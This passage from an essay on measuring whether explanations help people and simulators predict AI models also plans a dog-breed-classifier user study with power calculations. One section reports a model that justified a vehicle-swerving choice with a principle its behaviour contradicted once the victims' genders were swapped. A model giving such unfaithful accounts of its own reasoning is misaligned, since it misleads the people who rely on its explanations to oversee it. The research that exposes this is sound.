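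The experiment used 7,000 pairs of questions and five simulators, and produced about 1.26 million predictions. Explanations from every model raised the simulators' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors, net of the new errors they caused.

Those new errors can be serious. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again, and an average score would not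 reveal this error.

Mayne and colleagues also gave simulators explanations from other models that had given the same answer as the model being predicted. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some access to their own decision-making. But training might lead a model to give age extra weight both when it diagnoses patients and when it writes about diagnoses. Its explanations would then predict its answers well even if it had no access to how it reached them.

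### Learning about the model or about the question

An explanation can also help a simulator by clarifying the question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tests for this. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions.

Some explanations came from removing or changing parts of the passage and observing how the answer changed. A template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The models wrote other explanations themselves, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a reason afterwards. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each explanation changed the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

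| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

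The more fluent, reworded explanations helped the simulator much less than the stiff template with a whole sentence. Adding the most influential words to that template also reduced the gain, even though the explanation still included the sentence.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its benefit carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.2, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. In one example, the simulator had to predict an answer about the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which helps to predict any model that reads carefully enough to decline the question.

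The same problem arises when a newcomer learns to recognise terriers and so seems to have learned about the terrier classifier. With language models, researchers can control for it by showing the simulator another model's reasoning about the same question and counting only the extra gain from the tested model's own reasoning. Measured this way, Llama's reasoning added about 6 points instead of 24.

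The study also used trained students, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently made the students better at imitating the models. The influential sentences did not consistently help the students, although they had helped GPT-5-mini considerably when they were in its prompt. Arora and colleagues saw something similar in people, who lost most of the benefit of highlighted words once the highlights were removed.

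### The reader's starting point

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can help one reader and harm another. It introduces a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

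Karvonen and colleagues used explanations from thousands of such investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. Other language models then read these explanations and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. The explanations helped weak models predict but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The same explanation can help a weaker reader and hurt a stronger one. Suppose it points to the right prediction 70% of the time and the reader always follows it. A reader who would score 55% without it gains 15 percentage points, while one who would score 80% loses 10. The stronger reader can benefit only by recognising when the explanation is wrong.

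A score depends on both the explanation and who reads it. In the barn experiment, examples improved predictions of the classifier's successes in unfamiliar categories but worsened them in familiar ones. I-CEE applies the same idea by tailoring examples to what a person already knows, but Rong and colleagues tested this tailoring directly only on simulated users.

The same qualification applies to Karvonen and colleagues' other main result. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a strong simulator, three tools that describe activity inside the tested model. It predicted no better with any of them than from the conversation alone, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who found the conversation harder to follow might still have learned something from the tools.

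Hong and Roth compared a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, with a stronger one, GPT-4.1. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 points and the stronger one's by 15 or 16. The simulators could decline to make a prediction, which counted as wrong, so an explanation could raise the score just by making a simulator more likely to answer. The weaker simulator's larger gain may therefore not be further evidence that explanations do more for readers who know less.

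With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on questions that included extra background facts, the weaker simulator's score rose from 60% to 82%, while the stronger one's rose from 82% to 83%. However, the weaker simulator also attempted more of the questions, up from 67% to 95%, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 89% to 86%.

### Do simulators predict as people do?

Hong and Roth also gave some of their questions to the 28 volunteers whose accuracy rose by only two points, an NSG of about 5%, when they saw GPT-4's explanations. When the simulator, GPT-4.1, saw GPT-4's explanations, its accuracy rose by about 17 points on average, so a researcher who tested only the simulator would have expected people to benefit much more than they did.

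Part of this gap comes from the rules of the test, because the volunteers had to answer every question, while GPT-4.1 could skip some. The effect shows in the questions where Hong and Roth had replaced a word such as "all" with "some". GPT-4.1 attempted 39% of these without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and 66% after reading them. Its overall accuracy rose from 33% to 56%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 85%.

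If GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its score on these questions would have risen by about 10 points instead of 23. The same adjustment across all the tests of GPT-4's explanations cuts GPT-4.1's average gain from about 17 points to about 9. That is still well above the volunteers' two points, but the volunteers saw only a small selection of the questions, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

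The simulators and the volunteers also often made different predictions. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on the yes-or-no predictions. The weaker simulator agreed with people on 60% of them before explanations and 59% afterwards. For the stronger simulator, the published figures average 57% both times.

The weaker simulator also agreed with people more often on the kinds of questions they tended to get right. Before explanations were given, it agreed with them on 78% of the questions with extra background facts, where people were right 76% of the time. It agreed with them on 35% of the questions that changed a condition, where people were right 36% of the time. One of these asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. The figures are rough, since there were only about 50 questions of each kind. But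 they are what one would expect if the simulator was usually right and seldom shared people's mistakes, in which case it couldn't show a designer where users will go wrong.

Agreement between simulators doesn't establish that they can replace human participants. Three of Poché and colleagues' simulators made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but they may have been taking the same shortcut. A ranking of explanations can also depend on which simulator the researcher chooses. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did worse with all of them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* calls it an open question how closely such scores match human thinking.

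If the researcher has ruled out leakage and general help with the question, a gain in a simulator's accuracy shows that the explanation contains information a reader could use. A person might still fail to notice or understand that information, or lack the time to use it. The simulators in these studies also read only text, so their results are even weaker evidence about whether a saliency map helps someone predict an image classifier.

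A simulator's failure to improve with explanations is also limited evidence about whether explanations help people. The simulator may have already predicted the classifier correctly without the explanation, failed to use it, or been too weak to follow it. Poché and colleagues' results alone are consistent with more than one of these possibilities.

Simulators are better suited to checking an experiment before people take part. If a simulator can predict the output from the explanation without seeing the test item, the explanation may be giving away the answer. If it predicts most outputs from the category names alone, people who know the categories may be able to as well, and the researcher can look for harder items.

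## How large must a study be, and how should it be analysed?

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether helpful examples teach people anything lasting about a classifier that sorts photographs into Border terriers and Norwich terriers. Participants begin by judging whether pairs of photographs show the same breed, which measures their familiarity with the dogs without revealing the breed names. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of five groups:

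- The label-only group sees each photograph and the two breed names.
- The random group also sees four training photographs, two of each breed, drawn blindly.
- The misleading group sees four chosen to lead a learner away from the classifier's answer.
- The helpful group sees four chosen to lead a learner to it.
- The generic-label group sees the same helpful examples, but the breeds are called "Category A" and "Category B".

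In the first block, everyone predicts the classifier's output for the same 20 photographs and learns the output after each prediction. In the final block, they predict its output for 40 new photographs, with no feedback and no examples from which to copy the answer. The classifier is right on half of the photographs in each block. Every group can discover this from the feedback, so if the helpful group predicts better in the final block, greater suspicion of the classifier is less likely to be the only reason.

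### Calculating the sample

Suppose people with random examples would predict 60% of the outputs correctly and people with helpful ones 65%. The experimenter wants 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, four out of five such studies would find it statistically significant at the 5% level. If every answer were independent, the number needed in each group would be

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)².

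The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. The first bracket, squared, is about 7.85.
2. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary. It is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675.
3. The difference, squared, is 0.0025.
4. 7.85 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0025 gives about 1,470 answers per group.

With 40 answers from each person, this might seem to require only 37 people per group. But one person's answers are related. Someone who has noticed that the classifier relies on ear shape will get many photographs right, and someone who has misunderstood the task will get many wrong. The within-person correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (all the same). The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of answers needed:

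design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × *ρ*.

If *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Forty answers from one person then give about as much information as 14 answers from 14 different people. Each group needs 1,470 × 2.95 ≈ 4,340 answers, which takes 109 people at 40 answers each, or 545 people across the five groups. If the experimenter expects to exclude 5% of participants, recruiting 115 per group, or 575 in total, should be enough.

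Longer tests reduce the number of people needed, but only to a limit. Each group would need about 143 people with 20 photographs and about 83 with 150. Even with unlimited photographs, each group would need 73 people, because extra answers from the same people don't show how other people would do.

The value of 0.05 is a guess, but the barn experiment gives it some support. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals published by Yang and colleagues gives a correlation for overall accuracy of about 0.04 in the group with helpful examples and maps, and almost zero in the label-only group. In the group with explanations, the same calculation gives much higher correlations for the two separate rates, about 0.12 for specificity and 0.44 for sensitivity. The explanations seem to have made some people much more suspicious of the classifier than others. A suspicious person scores well on the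 classifier's errors and badly on its successes, so these differences largely cancel out in overall accuracy.

The table shows how many people other questions would require, with the same 40 photographs and 80% power.

| What the experimenter wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 65% against 60% | 108 |
| Accuracy of 61.4% against 58.9% | 444 |
| Specificity of 45% against 40% (*ρ* = 0.12, 20 photographs) | 251 |
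| A benefit that is 5 points larger for unfamiliar people than for familiar ones | 433 |
| A benefit that is 2.5 points larger for unfamiliar people than for familiar ones | 1,730 |

The second row shows what the barn experiment would have found if the classifier had been right on half of its photographs and people's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. With 108 people per group, an experiment has only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

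The last two rows concern an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. Suppose half of each group is familiar with terriers. The experimenter has to estimate the benefit of helpful examples separately in each half, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so detecting a five-point interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a five-point benefit. Detecting an interaction half that size takes four times as many people again. Varying familiarity within each person needs fewer people, because differences between people then mostly cancel out. The barn experiment did this by showing everyone both familiar and unfamiliar categories.

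### Published studies are usually much smaller

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The average was 95, and 81 studies had fewer than 100. A study that split 95 people into two groups and had each person predict 40 outputs would have 80% power only for differences of about 7.5 points or more. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 or 13 points on the same assumptions. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those papers listed their small sample as a limitation.

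Most papers on explanations don't test them with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user test" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of these had tested their method on people. That is 0.7% of the total, but the true share must be higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of test. The total also includes papers that propose no explanation method and so have nothing to test. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, gives an estimate that seems more realistic. It covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated their methods with users.

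Even the 128 papers often provide weak evidence. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### People and photographs both vary

Answers about the same photograph are related too. If one Norwich terrier looks exactly like a Border terrier, nearly everyone will call it a Border terrier, whichever group they are in. When all five groups see the same 40 photographs, differences in difficulty between photographs affect every group and mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. But helpful examples may work better for some photographs than for others, and that variation doesn't cancel out.

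Suppose the benefit averages 5 points over all possible photographs, with a standard deviation of 10 points from one photograph to another. The average benefit over 40 photographs will differ from the true average by about 1.6 points (10 ÷ √40) by chance, however many people take part. This variation would reduce the power of the planned study from 80% to about 55%. If the experimenter instead drew each person's 40 photographs from a pool of 200, the power would be about 74%.

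Yang and colleagues did not allow for differences between images, so their small *p*-values are stronger evidence of how other people would do with the same photographs than of how anyone would do with new ones. Hase and Bansal calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling both people and test items, so the intervals reflect chance variation in both, which is one reason they are so wide.

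A mixed-effects logistic regression handles both. It has fixed effects, which describe the questions the experimenter wants to answer, and random effects, which describe how people and photographs vary. For the comparison between helpful and random examples, the model is

log odds of a correct prediction = *β*₀ + *β*₁*H* + *β*₂*W* + *β*₃*F* + *β*₄*HW* + *β*₅*HF* + *β*₆*WF* + *β*₇*HWF* + (*u* + *vW*) + (*s* + *tH*).

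*H* is 1 for a person with helpful examples and 0 for a person with random ones. *W* is ½ if the classifier is wrong about the photograph and −½ if it is right. *F* is the person's score on the familiarity test minus the average score. Each of the other three groups has its own term, defined in the same way as *H*.

The first pair of brackets holds the random effects for each person. The term *u* is how well they predict in general, and *v* is how much better or worse they do on the classifier's errors, so *v* will be high for a suspicious person. The second pair holds the random effects for each photograph. The term *s* is how easy it is, and *t* is how much more or less than average helpful examples improve predictions about it.

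| Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| *β*₁ | Do helpful examples improve prediction more than random ones, averaged over the classifier's successes and errors? |
| *β*₂ | With random examples, do people predict errors better or worse than successes? |
| *β*₃ | With random examples, do people who know terriers predict better overall? |
| *β*₄ | Do helpful examples help more with errors than with successes? |
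| *β*₅ | Does the benefit of helpful examples depend on familiarity? |
| *β*₆ | With random examples, does familiarity help less with errors than with successes, as belief projection would predict? |
| *β*₇ | Do helpful examples weaken that pattern? |

If *β*₄ is clearly positive but *β*₁ is close to zero, the helpful examples have probably made people more suspicious without making them better at prediction. A negative *β*₆ and a positive *β*₇ would match what Yang and colleagues found with examples, though *β*₇ could also be positive because the examples taught newcomers to recognise terriers.

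If the experimenter coded *W* as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, as many people would by default, *β*₁ would measure the benefit only for the photographs that the classifier got right. Someone who reported it as the overall benefit could be badly wrong.

All the coefficients are in log odds, so a rise from 60% to 65% is a difference of 0.21. The sample-size formula above doesn't use this model, so it gives only a starting point. A better method is to simulate the study by generating a thousand sets of invented answers with plausible values for every term, fitting the model to each set and counting how often *β*₁ is significant. A small pilot study can supply rough values for the random effects.

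### What to decide before collecting data

An experimenter who has seen the results can nearly always find a measure, subgroup or exclusion rule that makes an explanation look effective. It is safer to publish the following decisions beforehand.

The study will be judged on a single primary outcome, prediction accuracy in the final block. Comparing this accuracy between helpful and random examples tests whether it matters how the examples are selected. Sensitivity, specificity and *d′* are secondary outcomes that help explain the main result.

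A study with one primary comparison doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. But researchers might consider four comparisons equally important, for instance helpful versus random, helpful versus label-only, misleading versus random, and real names versus generic labels. If no effect were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Šidák correction brings this back to 5% by requiring each *p*-value to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or 0.0127. At that threshold, each group needs about 153 people instead of 108.

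The smallest effect worth detecting should depend on how the explanations will be used. An improvement of five percentage points means two more correct predictions out of 40. That may not justify the effort of looking at four examples every time in a hobbyist's dog app, but even one point might matter for a medical classifier. Many researchers instead take the effect from an earlier study, which is risky because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect.

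The mix of items also has to be fixed, since it can determine whether an explanation appears to help. To estimate how well users would do in practice, the experimenter can reweight the results to match the classifier's real error rate, but should state that rate in advance.

Exclusion rules can stop the groups in a study from being comparable. Yang and colleagues excluded people who took less than a second per trial. Someone shown only a label has less to look at than someone shown four examples, so a careless person may fail a speed rule in one group and pass it in the other. It is better to exclude people who fail a check given before random assignment, and to report the results both with and without any later exclusions.

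A study also needs a rule, set before anyone sees the data, for handling suspected chatbot use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by language models. Of these 44, 57% had excluded such answers, 27% had kept them with a warning label and 14% without special treatment. Respondents could choose more than one option. Because practice varies this much, an experimenter who decides after seeing the data could easily choose the option that gives the result they prefer.

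### Reading a null result

A study that is too small can miss a real effect. If the helpful group scores one point higher than the random group and the difference is not significant, that result alone is not enough to conclude that helpful examples don't work.

An equivalence test checks whether the effect is too small to matter. The experimenter sets a margin beforehand, here five points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit of five points or more and the other to rule out a loss that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. The same conclusion follows if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

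With 109 people per group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the 90% interval extends about 3 points either way. Three possible results show how this works:

| Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 to +4 | −2.5 to +4.5 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |
| +3 | 0 to +6 | −0.5 to +6.5 | Inconclusive |
| +6 | +3 to +9 | +2.5 to +9.5 | Helpful examples improve prediction |

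If the true difference were zero, the planned study would have about a 74% chance of establishing equivalence. Raising this to 80% would take about 121 people per group. This small increase is worthwhile because it makes the study more likely to produce a negative result that others can use.

Many null results in this field are inconclusive in this sense. For example, every confidence interval that Hase and Bansal reported for their explanation methods is too wide to rule out an effect of five points.

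### Finding people and keeping their attention

Participants must understand that they are predicting the classifier's answer, not naming the dog. Otherwise, their answers will look like those of someone who projects their own beliefs onto the classifier. Before random assignment, researchers can check comprehension by showing participants a Norwich terrier that the classifier labelled "Border terrier" and asking which answer would have earned a point. Hase and Bansal used such a screening test and excluded two people who scored low. They also checked that participants knew the classifier would be wrong on half of the items.

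Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to think about the classifier. At five cents for each correct prediction, a person who got everything right in the final block would earn an extra $2, but improving from 60% to 65% would earn only ten cents more. The experimenter should announce the total at the end, since a running total would act as feedback. A drawback of bonuses is that they make the test less like ordinary use, where people aren't paid to study explanations.

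The cost is modest. At the $15 an hour that Hase and Bansal paid, 575 people taking 15 minutes each would cost about $2,200, plus bonuses and the recruitment platform's fees.

Experts are harder to find. Suh and colleagues found that many papers tested students when the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists, and that others relied on two or three experts. For the terrier classifier, online workers can represent the owner of a dog app but not a breeder, who has much stronger beliefs to project onto the classifier. With 20 breeders in each group and a within-person correlation of 0.05, the experimenter could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points, however many photographs each breeder saw. The experimenter could instead show every breeder helpful examples for one pair of breeds and random examples for another, switching the pairs for half of the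 breeders. Each breeder then serves as their own comparison, so the study needs far fewer of them.

Since 2022, online workers have also been able to ask a chatbot for the answer. In this study, a chatbot shown the photograph would probably name the true breed. With an even mix of photographs the classifier gets right and wrong, those answers would score 50% in every group and shrink the differences between groups. If a chatbot supplied 10% of the answers, a five-point benefit would be measured as 4.5 points, and the study would need about 23% more people.

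How often participants use a language model to answer depends on the platform and the task. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones with both written and multiple-choice questions. They suspected 8% of 50 participants of using a language model on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, where Yang and colleagues had recruited before chatbots were widely available. They based these suspicions mainly on copying and pasting and on participants' own reports, and both samples are small, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be chance.

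The best evidence on how often participants use language models to complete online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to records of 712,930 submissions they made to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one study copied or pasted in ways that might indicate a language model, but people copy and paste for many other reasons.

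If 1% of the 575 planned participants used ChatGPT, that would be about six people, too few to affect the results much. The true figure could be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues could not see what workers did with other chatbots. Limiting the task to two options would not prevent chatbot use, since about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's own detector would not catch it either, because it checks only written answers. Assisted submissions were also more common in better-paid studies, so a generous bonus might encourage them. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

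Preventing chatbot use is difficult. Xu and Malkin found no chatbot use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI, and found it in four of the 50 they hadn't asked, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Disabling copying and pasting would do little in the terrier study, because participants could take a screenshot of the dog.

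Comprehension checks are useful even though language models can answer them easily. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67.4% of the participants suspected of using one passed their checks, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that these suspected participants used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

Some programs can now complete a whole survey without a person. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them and found that no single check reliably caught them all, but that written answers distinguished them from people better than timing or ratings did. The terrier study should therefore end with an open question about how the classifier seems to tell the breeds apart. The answers would help to identify programs, and would also show whether the people who predicted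 well had noticed anything true about the classifier.
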